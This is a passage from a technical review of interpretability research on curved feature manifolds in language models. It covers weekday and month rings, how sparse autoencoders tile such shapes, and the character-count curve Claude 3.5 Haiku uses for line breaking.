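The radius formula implies that the circle with two cycles is always at least half as wide as the circle with one. The months should therefore lie on a ring that bends up and down through further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found that the third component bends this ring into a saddle.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already seen such bends in the clusters that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B. They scaled every reconstructed point to length one, which removes differences in intensity, and plotted three components. The loops of days and months both curved through the third dimension, which the original two-dimensional plots left out.

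If a ring bends, the straight-line distance between two points on it is a poor guide to how far apart they are in meaning. Modell and colleagues asked when distance along the curve is a better one. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days from one to another. They then make two assumptions:

1. Each value has its own direction in activation space, and the direction changes continuously with the value.
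2. For values z and z′ that are close together, the cosine similarity of their directions is g(d²), where d is the distance between z and z′, and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

The first assumption implies that a cyclic feature forms a closed loop and a timeline forms a curve with two ends. The second fixes lengths. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When d is small, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0))·d. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

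length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the feature

The factor is the same everywhere, so distances along the curve are proportional to distances between values, however much the curve bends. Unlike Karkada and colleagues, Modell and colleagues start from an assumption about activations and do not derive it from text. Translation symmetry is one reason the assumption might be true.

They tested the theorem on a text-embedding model from OpenAI. For the dates of the year, distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For colours, they found the match only weakly plausible. They also had to reduce the embeddings to a few principal components first, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. The theorem therefore describes the calendar part of these vectors better than the vectors as a whole.

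Modell and colleagues suggest that bending through more dimensions is useful because it lets inner products in later layers pick out more functions of the position along the curve, such as its square. That may be true of language models, but word embeddings have the same bends and no later layers to benefit from them. The statistics alone are therefore enough to produce the bends, whether or not a model uses them.

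The theory also helps explain the strangest of the original rings, the one formed by the years of the twentieth century. Similarity can fall with distance on a timeline as it does on a cycle, but the ends of a timeline do not join. Karkada and colleagues proved that the components are still waves in this case, but they complete a fractional number of cycles and together trace an open curve. When two components are plotted, the curve may bend around far enough to look like a circle.

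Modell and colleagues found such a curve when they replotted GPT-2's cluster of years. The years were in almost perfect order along it, with a rank correlation above 0.99 on one measure and 0.97 on another, but they were unevenly spaced. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Translation symmetry therefore holds only loosely for years, because recent years are more distinct from one another than early ones. The researchers chose this scale after the number of years between dates had failed to match distance along the curve, so the close fit is less impressive than a successful prediction would be.

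PCA can produce waves like these from data that change smoothly but do not oscillate. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes them as "phantom oscillations", and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) similarly warns that turning points in such plots need support from other evidence. The loop in a two-dimensional plot of the years is probably such an effect, and the real finding is that neighbouring years have similar vectors.

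The weekday ring does not depend on PCA. Gupta and colleagues computed the shortest round trip through the seven average activations in the full activation space, and the days came in calendar order along that route.

### Correlated features under compression

Karkada and colleagues explain the ring without mentioning superposition. Prieto and colleagues reach a similar result within the theory of superposition by dropping the assumption that features are unrelated. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues noticed that correlated features sometimes merged in their toy networks, and took this as a hint that superposition and PCA interact.

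In the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, each input is a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, recorded as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros for the words that do and do not occur in it. A network compresses the list x into m numbers and rebuilds it. If wᵢ is the vector for word i, the rebuilt value is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), where j runs over all the other words

This sum is the interference, and it can improve the reconstruction, although the usual account treats it as noise. If words i and j often occur together, a positive inner product between their vectors helps, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. For example, in a block with no other words, the network reconstructs "Christmas" at about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of real blocks that contain "Christmas", the other words improve its reconstruction, and "December" is one of the words that help.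 The vectors for the twelve months nearly cancel when added, so a block that contains all of them does not make the network falsely reconstruct "Christmas".

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the word vectors add up to 10,000 if every word has its own vector of length one, but only to m if the network projects the data onto its m main directions, as PCA does. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the projection, and so does a small m.

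PCA on the raw ones and zeros for the twelve months gave a circle before any training, because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. The vectors the network learned with m = 1,000 had the same shape. The researchers found the same for the days of the week in OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used to train the GPT-2 autoencoder.

The ring disappeared once the network had enough dimensions. In a simpler test with twelve artificial features that had cyclic correlations, the network arranged them in a circle when m was below 6. From 6 to 10, it put them in opposite pairs, much as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, and at 12 it gave every feature its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia network, the months lost their ring at a smaller m than the Roman numerals did, probably because months are more common and so get their own directions sooner.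 Mistral 7B still has both rings with 4,096 dimensions, but predicting the width at which a language model would lose them requires knowing how many features the model represents.

An important difference between the experiment and a language model is that a block of text can contain January and February at once, while a language model's activation on the word "January" concerns a single month. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, and its output vectors for the months formed a ring too. However, they trained it to report which words had occurred so far, which rewards learning which words occur together much more directly than next-word prediction does.

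### Rings with and without arithmetic

Mendel had objected that superposition doesn't explain where features are placed, and these results supply much of the missing explanation. If the activations for the days lie on a ring because of their contexts, decoder vectors that point towards them will also be in calendar order. The explanation is also short, since it replaces a table of 49 similarities for the seven days with four. It therefore avoids Scherlis's complaint that a full list of correlations is nearly the same thing as the vectors. But it works only for words on a scale that someone has already identified, such as the time of year, and most of the groupings that impressed Mendel have no such scale.

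The same results weaken the inference that a model with the ring can do modular arithmetic. GPT-2 has the ring but cannot do the sums, and word embeddings have a ring of months but cannot compute anything. Llama-3.1-8B can do the sums, but Feucht and colleagues found that it does them in base 10 and fails at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Text statistics can account for the ring in all of these models, without any need for modular arithmetic.

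Circles sometimes form because a task needs them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 and showed it each pair only once, so the data contained no correlations for it to copy. The network still represented the numbers by sines and cosines. It answered 94% of sums correctly when only those directions were kept, and 3% when they were removed. The researchers suggest distinguishing such circles from those that come from the statistics of the data by checking whether the arrangement follows patterns of co-occurrence. The weekday ring does follow them, which favours a statistical origin, since addition does not require calendar order. However, a ring that began in the statistics could still become useful for a task later.

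The evidence of how training text shapes a language model is more direct for numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for repeating patterns in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. They found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system, including old word embeddings and even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. But a linear probe could not always read a number's last digit from vectors with a period-10 pattern. In a controlled comparison, an LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer. The probe worked well on the transformer but no better than chance on the LSTM, because the LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit were scattered so widely that the groups for different digits overlapped.

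Fu and colleagues then changed the training text of 300-million-parameter transformers. When they replaced every number with a random one but kept each number's usual frequency, the periodic patterns remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The structure that the probe could read therefore came from the contexts in which numbers appear, as the theory of Karkada and colleagues would suggest. Models trained only on addition also learned circles when the numbers were long enough to span several tokens, which forced the models to add modulo 1,000.

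Engels and colleagues could read the day from the weekday ring in Mistral and change the model's answer by altering the ring, so it passes the test that the LSTM failed. This makes it more than a faint statistical trace, even if it arose from the statistics of the training text.

Fixed word statistics may explain how a language model first arranges the times of year, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the arrangement can change with the question. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave three small language models short texts in which people did things on different dates. For each of several candidate shapes, they measured how well a linear projection of the activations reproduced the shape's distances on held-out examples. A circle fitted best in all three models when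 the question was who acted first, but separate clusters fitted best when it was who was born in a given season. Adding noise to the directions they had found made the models' answers worse, while equal noise in random directions had little effect.

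## How well sparse autoencoders capture curved structures

An SAE has to describe a language model's circle of days of the week with latents that each have one fixed direction. Engels and colleagues trained toy SAEs on circles, and these SAEs either used two latents at every point or spread up to ten around the circle. Bhalla and colleagues used this contrast to explain more generally how SAEs represent curved shapes, then tested which solution larger SAEs learn.

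### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from different manifolds, with only a few manifolds present at once. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the one-dimensional picture. They treat it as a working model and do not claim that real networks follow it.

In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. The group can have at most as many latents as the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, so at most two for a ring. If the SAE instead uses a larger group, with different latents active on different parts of the manifold, it tiles the manifold, either by shattering or by dilution. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the ring and rarely overlaps with the others. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set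 changes gradually around the ring.

| Regime | Latents for a ring | Active at one point | How pairs of latents behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | Both | Active together |
| Shattering | Many | One or two | Mostly exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many | Several | Some active together, some exclude each other |

All three can reconstruct activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error does not reveal which one an SAE has learned.

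Capturing a flat ring with two latents is harder than the definition suggests, because latents cannot be negative. The toy SAE could do it only by using its offset to shift the whole circle. In a language model the offset is the same for every token, so it cannot shift the weekday ring only when a weekday occurs. A cone like the one in GPT-2 does not need this shift. Capturing it would take three latents, whose decoder vectors could surround the cone so that all three are active at every point.

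Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an idealised SAE captures a manifold in k dimensions if k of its decoder vectors span those dimensions, its reconstruction is accurate enough, and every pair of vectors in its dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a ring (k = 2), this limit is 1/3. Engels and colleagues found their clusters in Mistral 7B by linking latents with similarities of at least 0.5, so the dictionary they used does not meet the similarity condition.

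### Shapes with a known answer

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues generated data from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in 128 dimensions, and scaled them to the same average size. Each test point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise.

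They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty. They tried nine values of k from 3 to 25. For each shape, they selected decoder vectors one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. They then checked how well the selected latents alone could rebuild the shape's true contribution.

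When very few latents were active, the SAEs used the same latents for unrelated shapes. With more active latents, a compact group spanned each shape. When even more were active, many of the latents active at each point were redundant, and individual latents became less specific.

Bhalla and colleagues report that capture was best at about k = 4. This is surprising because the shapes average between two and three dimensions each, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten active latents. When they later looked at which latents were active together, the groups for different shapes were clearest at k between about 8 and 16, which is closer to that estimate. In this benchmark, the sparsity setting therefore matters a great deal, but no single value is clearly best.

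### Mostly dilution in Llama

The researchers then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five types:

- Standard SAEs have a sparsity penalty on the sum of the latent values.
- JumpReLU SAEs silence any latent below a learned threshold.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents per token.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit on average over a batch of tokens.
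- Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries of increasing size.

Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For the main analysis, Bhalla and colleagues kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in activations.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the same selection procedure to the curved shapes they had found with prompts about days, years, colours, temperatures and other topics. As they added latents, accuracy kept improving well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies, then levelled off. If the SAEs had captured these shapes, two or three latents should have been enough for a simple one. They conclude that current SAEs are mostly in the dilution regime. But this result is an average over shapes and SAE types, so it doesn't establish that the weekday ring in particular was diluted.

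A plot of the space around the weekday ring coloured each point by its most active latent. The colours formed separate regions for individual days, which were wedges in TopK SAEs and had straighter boundaries in standard SAEs. A map of only the most active latent always divides the space into regions, even if ten other latents are active at the same point, so these regions alone don't establish shattering.

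Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit of a year, active once every ten years, and others for the decade, so the latents did not each cover a single stretch of years. The year 1987, for example, might activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. A search for neighbouring stretches of a curve could easily miss how these latents fit together. The last-digit latents resemble those that Gould and colleagues found in 2023.

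Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of recovering a tiled shape. Engels and colleagues had summed the contributions of the latents in a cluster. Using three latents each for days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues got a more faithful picture by projecting the original activation onto the span of the three decoder vectors. This projection keeps variation that the three latents fail to encode, but it also includes anything else the model represents in the same directions.

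### Grouping latents by joint activity

Before anyone can rebuild an unknown shape, they need to know which latents belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues look for this in the latents' activity. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active on a token and to −1 if it is silent, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j are related given the activity of all the others. If two latents often occur together only because both tend to accompany a third, their correlation is high but their coupling is zero.

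The three regimes also differ in their couplings. Bhalla and colleagues count each positive coupling as 1 and each negative one as −1, then average over all pairs in a group. In capture, the group is small and the average is near 1. In shattering, the group is large and the average is near −1. In dilution, the group is also large, but the average falls in between. There is no sharp boundary between shattering and dilution. For example, if ten latents tile a ring and only neighbours have positive couplings, 10 of the 45 pairs are positive and 35 are negative. The average is −0.56, which could count as either regime, depending on the threshold.

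The method groups latents with a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. It uses only the strength of the couplings, not their signs, so latents that exclude one another can still end up together. The researchers then run PCA on each group's activity and look for a sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components, which would suggest a low-dimensional shape.

On the artificial data, the groups matched the original shapes. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, three topics they already knew about. They also found a new group for epistemic uncertainty in scientific text, which tracks how imprecise a measurement is. Few people would have thought to look for this structure with prompts. The only evidence for it is a plot, whereas for several of the known shapes they also changed activations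 and observed the effect on Llama's output.

The method works least well on dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in most of their SAEs. Shattering and capture both give clear groups, but dilution mixes positive and negative couplings. A dictionary of 32,768 latents also has about 537 million pairs, and estimating the coupling between two rare latents takes a lot of text. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround until better tools exist.

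### Direction against joint activity

According to Michaud's comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, direction had been useful for grouping latents in 2024 and joint activity had not. Bhalla and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They compared nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, using five measures of similarity. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent is active given that another is) separated the three topics best. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors and correlation between activation strengths did not separate them.

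Conditional co-activation is closely related to the Jaccard similarity that Michaud had tried. If each of two latents is active on 80% of the tokens that activate the other, their Jaccard similarity is 0.67. The Ising model's extra sophistication therefore does not fully explain the disagreement. But the two tests differed in almost every other respect.

| | Engels and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues |
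|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 |
| SAEs | Trained with a sparsity penalty | Five types, most of them aiming for a set number of active latents |
| Latents compared | Whole dictionaries of 24,576 and 65,536 | Nine |
| Sign of success | Recognisable rings in plots | High similarity within each topic and low similarity between topics |

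One likely reason is that the SAEs differ in how many latents they allow to be active. The Mistral SAEs had a penalty that strongly discouraged using two weekday latents at once. A latent for Monday and one for Thursday would then rarely be active together, so their joint activity would be a poor guide to whether they belong together. A TopK SAE that keeps 64 latents has no such penalty within that limit, so several weekday latents can be active on the same token, and joint activity would be a much better guide. If this is right, the two results do not contradict each other, because they describe different kinds of SAE.

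The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Bhalla and colleagues use only the top three weekday latents rather than a complete family. If they chose these with the procedure from their other experiments, they removed each selected direction from the data before choosing the next, which favours latents that point in different directions. Suppose seven latents lie evenly around a flat ring. After the first choice, the best second one is two sevenths of a turn away, with a cosine similarity of −0.22 to the first. The procedure passes over the first latent's neighbours on the ring, which have a cosine similarity of 0.62 to it, although the 2024 method depends on chains of such neighbours.

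The weekday prompts had the form "It's {time} on {day}", and Gupta and colleagues found that the hour accounts for most of the variation in very similar sentences, so some of the three "day" latents may respond mainly to the time. Although the days were part of this comparison, Bhalla and colleagues do not list them among the shapes that the full Ising method recovered without labels. Their results are good evidence that latents can belong together without having similar directions, but nine latents are too few to show that direction is generally a poor guide.

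Other work suggests that grouping latents by direction and by joint activity often gives roughly similar clusters. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), Li, Michaud, Engels and colleagues found that latents that activate together also lie together in space far more than they would by chance. Latents for mathematics and code, for example, form a "lobe". But this holds for sufficiently large clusters, and a lobe for a broad subject is very different from a ring of a few weekday latents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents by joint activity in Gemma 2 2B and in GPT-2 small, where Michaud's attempt had failed, and found clusters they considered worth examining as case studies. They also question whether separate latents for each day reflect how the model represents weekdays, since SAEs tend to assign one latent to each item even when the model combines several more general features.

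A fair comparison would run both methods on the same SAEs, including the ones from 2024. For several topics, the researchers would list every latent that responds to the topic, including those with similar directions. They would measure direction and joint activity on the same ordinary text, because latents for colours and weekdays could never be active together in prompts that mention only one of them. They would then cluster the whole dictionary by each measure and count how many topics had their latents stay together. Repeating this as the number of active latents increases would test the explanation above. Direction should work best when few latents are active, and joint activity when many are. Engels and colleagues' suggestion of linking latents that are close on either measure might work reasonably well throughout.

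### Dictionaries made of blocks

Grouping would be unnecessary if the dictionary contained multidimensional units from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single latents with blocks of several directions. Each block g has a set of directions D_g and a short list of numbers z_g, which may be positive or negative. The method tries to minimise

½‖x − Σ z_gD_g‖² + λ·(number of active blocks)

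A single two-dimensional block could then represent a weekday ring as z_g = s(cos θ, sin θ). The angle θ would encode the day, and the length s would encode its strength. The penalty is the same at every angle, so it doesn't favor splitting the ring into separate days. Any two perpendicular axes in the plane would also work equally well.

Counting blocks exactly is too slow for training, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations. The first keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g. The second does the same but makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses them for encoding as well as decoding. The third shrinks all blocks and drops those that reach zero. On artificial mixtures of known shapes, all three recovered individual shapes with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. In their published forms, two related methods, SMIXAE and MFA, broke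 up or flattened many of the shapes.

The artificial data followed the model from which Fel and colleagues derived the method, so that test is close to a best case. Their tests on real networks used vision models. In DINOv3, most of the features they recovered had between two and four dimensions, and some represented lighting and shadows. In InceptionV1, they found that the neurons responding to curves of different orientations all read from one continuous manifold. Olah and Batson had started from this example in 2023.

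These results make blocks a promising way to look for rings in language models, but they do not show how well that would work. The user also has to choose the block size. A block with two directions could hold a ring, or two unrelated features that often occur together, so the user would still have to check whether its contents are irreducible.

### The case for stable, single directions

Bhalla and colleagues see individual latents as somewhat arbitrary pieces of a larger shape. When they compared different SAEs, the decoder vectors matched only weakly, but the latents' activity on any one manifold was organised in much the same way. They attribute this to each SAE dividing the same curve differently, which would also explain earlier evidence of instability. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that changing only the random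 starting point changes which latents an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) concluded that latents in large SAEs are often combinations of latents in smaller ones, so no dictionary size yields a unique and complete set.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that every representation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, or atoms, and ask what SAEs of different sizes should then learn. Their main theorem implies that a larger dictionary recovers more of the most common atoms while keeping those that a smaller one had already found. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A good dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

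pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The theorem also requires the SAE to allow the right number of active latents.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while the same collections shared at most 15% of their principal components, and usually almost none. The SAE directions were much more stable than the earlier work would suggest, though Peng and colleagues have not tested the residual streams in which researchers found the weekday rings.

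Two directions counted as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so latents from different tilings of the same ring can match. For example, suppose two SAEs each tile a flat ring with ten evenly spaced latents, starting at unrelated angles. Every latent in one SAE still has a partner in the other within 18 degrees, a similarity of at least 0.95. Any even tiling with four or more latents would meet the threshold. Stable directions are therefore evidence against SAEs learning something entirely different each time, but not against some latents being pieces of a ring. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents are active, which should be more sensitive to differences in starting angle, and about 60% to 66% still matched.

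In Peng and colleagues' theory, clusters of similar latents can also arise when an SAE learns combinations of atoms, called molecules. Suppose a model has separate atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". A small SAE may learn one latent that combines all three. A somewhat larger one may learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", which have similar directions because both contain "pet". A large enough SAE with enough active latents should separate the atoms, and the similarity should disappear. Among latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many active latents, so its size may not be the only cause.

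Weekday latents could also be molecules, meaning combinations of simpler features, or atoms. In a family of GPT-2 SAEs, the SAE with 768 latents has a single weekday latent, whose direction is close to the average of the separate day latents in the SAE with 49,152. If the smaller SAEs mix a shared "weekday" atom with one atom per day, that would explain why the day latents cluster, but clustering by direction could then stop working as SAEs improve. A shared atom cannot explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, because it makes every pair of days equally similar.

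Peng and colleagues look for curved structures in the latents' activity. Their theory requires small sets of atoms to be linearly independent, and three directions in one plane never are, so the atoms for the seven days of the week can't form a flat ring. They gave one of the embedding models all 366 dates, such as "February 29", and picked out twelve latents related to months. PCA on the activity of these latents, without their decoder vectors, produced much the same shape as PCA on the full embeddings. Eight colour latents did the same for a range of colours. If each date activated only one of the twelve month latents, and all equally strongly, the months would be equally far apart, so the ring must come from dates that activate more than one. The researchers chose these latents by inspecting the data, so the results show that atoms can produce a ring but not how often they do.

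The weekday ring in Gemma 2 2B also appears in the latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a model similar to an SAE whose latents help predict the MLP outputs of several layers. In a 2026 replication at layer 20, the average latent values for the seven days formed a circle in calendar order. The days looked far more distinct in the latents than in the activations, but subtracting the average from the activations removed most of the difference. The replication computed the latents by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding an offset. Without a threshold that sets weak latents to zero, this step would turn almost any ring in the activations into another ring or an ellipse, so the result is only weak evidence that the latents themselves encode the order.

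Twelve latents whose overlapping activity traces a ring are what Bhalla and colleagues would call a tiling. We cannot tell from the plots alone whether the ring or the latents are more fundamental, and the named months give natural places to divide the ring in either case. Colours without common names would be a better test, because atoms should appear at the same hues in independently trained SAEs, while an arbitrary tiling could start anywhere. For weekdays, one could look at a large SAE in which "weekday" has its own latent. If the days are unrelated atoms, the remaining similarities between their decoder vectors should be about the same for every pair. If they lie on a ring, neighbouring days would still have similar vectors, and days on opposite sides would have vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions.

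## How latents led to a curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a family of latents for positions along a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model from 2024. These positions have no common names, so the latents cannot simply follow words, as latents for months might. The latents led the researchers to a curve that the model uses to determine where a line should end.

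### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict this text well, a model has to predict the line breaks. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths in characters. It has to work out the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word fits.

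In the researchers' main example, lines can have at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed all the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it usually predicted the breaks correctly.

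### From latents to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand this behaviour without latents, by training probes and by copying activations from one run to another, but made little progress. They later attributed this to not knowing to distinguish the width of the lines from the count in the current line, not expecting the model to represent the width only on newline tokens, and starting with probes for a single direction.

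A commenter on *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a post about directions in the vectors that models learn for tokens, had run into similar trouble. They reported that removing the direction for token length from Pythia-70m had little or no effect on the model's line breaks. Someone else replied that the same kind of change had a large effect in another model. The commenter wondered whether several directions encode length. Gurnee and colleagues later found that in Haiku, the average vectors for tokens of 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle that also bends through a third dimension.

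The team made progress after turning to a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but each of its latents can span several layers. The team drew an attribution graph for the aluminum example, showing which latents strengthened or weakened which others on that prompt. Two latents active on the word "called" seemed to respond to position in the line, one at about 35 to 55 characters and the other at about 45 to 65.

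To find the rest of the family, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activity at every character count. Ten latents rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Their ranges overlap, so two are active at once for most counts, and the ranges widen further along the line. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that respond when the animal is at a particular location.

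Latents that take over from one another in this way could each cover part of a curve. To check, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components explained 95% of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve in these six dimensions, and in the first three, it looks something like a helix. Rebuilding the activations from only the ten latents gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors.

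The 95% is a share of the differences between average activations. Averaging removes most of what distinguishes one sentence from another, so the figure does not measure how much of an ordinary activation relates to the character count.

### What a good linear probe leaves open

A linear probe could also predict the character count from activations after layer 1, with an R² of 0.985. It would be natural to conclude that the model represents the count along a straight line. But a probe only needs one direction along which the reading rises steadily, and it ignores what happens in every other direction. Suppose a model places count i on an ordinary helix:

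(cos ωi, sin ωi, ci)

A probe that reads the third coordinate recovers i with an R² of 1, even though the points wind around an axis. If a later layer uses only the first two coordinates, the probe has found a direction that the layer does not use. Similarly, in the small network that Hindupur, Fel and Ba studied, an accurate probe mostly missed the direction used for comparing numbers.

The count isn't obviously easier to read from the curve than from the line, either. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about five characters. The researchers also trained a probe to choose among 150 separate counts, and it had the same typical error. The case for the curve therefore depends on how the model uses it.

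### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the subspace in two ways. They first set the part of the activation inside it to zero at one early layer, and compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. This suggests that the model uses the subspace mainly for line-breaking, although other features could share its dimensions.

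The second test changed the count in the aluminum example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at the true count of 42 and μ_c the average at some other count c, the new activation is

a* = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers made this change at three neighbouring early layers, on the last two tokens of the prompt. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered whether the model broke the line.

Engels and colleagues ran only the replacement test on the weekday ring, so the evidence that a model depends on the representation is stronger for character counts. But neither replacing points on the curve nor removing its subspace shows that the curve's shape matters. Removing the subspace would also remove a count stored along a straight line inside it, and the replacements all came from the curve.

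### Rotating one curve against another

The better evidence on shape comes from the attention heads that detect the end of a line. An attention head decides how much one token should draw on an earlier one by computing a score. It multiplies the current token's activation x by a matrix W_Q and the earlier token's activation y by a matrix W_K, then takes the inner product:

score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y)

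The model represents the character count at the current token and the line width at the newline ending an earlier line, each along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for every count and every width, then compared the probes' directions before and after applying an attention head's two matrices. Beforehand, each count's direction was most similar to that of the equal width, but their cosine similarity was at most about 0.25. The matrices of one "boundary head" aligned each count's direction almost perfectly with that of a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost none of this alignment.

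On a simple circle, the calculation is easy to follow. Put the count at angle ωi and the width at angle ωk, and let the head rotate the count forward by ωε. The score is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

If the line covers less than a full turn, this is highest when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for lines of any width.

The score could not peak this way if the count i and the width k each lay on a straight line. It would then have the form a + bi + ck + dik, with a, b, c and d fixed. For a given width, this changes at a constant rate as the count grows, so the head could not use it to detect that the edge is near. The head's calculation therefore needs more than one coordinate, which makes the count curve stronger evidence for multidimensional features than the weekday ring.

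Models don't have to compare quantities this way. Hindupur and colleagues showed that Qwen compares numbers using straight directions. But line-breaking depends on the distance between the numbers, and their task requires only the order.

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain. The first head's output, for example, was similar with 5 and with 17 remaining. Haiku has several boundary heads, as the researchers had predicted after finding the first. Each rotates by a different amount and is most informative over a different range. Each head's output varies almost along a single line, but their sum forms a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances fairly evenly. The researchers repeated the removal and replacement tests on this smaller subspace, with similar results.

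### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model still has to compare the space remaining with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the layers, the two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. Ignoring the curvature, we can write the activation as

i·u + j·v

where i is now the number of characters remaining, j is the length of the next token, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. A reading along u − v gives i − j. The word fits if this is zero or more, so a single flat boundary separates the cases where the line should break from those where it should continue. If both quantities lay along the same direction, 8 characters remaining with a 9-character word would look the same as 9 remaining with an 8-character word.

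Gurnee and colleagues found such a boundary from averaged activations in three dimensions and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, so a randomly chosen token before a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku cannot always predict the next word. The researchers also think the model must do something more complicated for words of several tokens, but they did not work out what.

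### How the model builds the count

Most of the counting happens in attention heads in the first two layers. A head in the first layer attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its attention pattern roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, it defaults to about 40 characters and adjusts this estimate up or down depending on whether the tokens it attends to are long or short.

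The output of each of these heads lies close to a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers raise this to 0.97.

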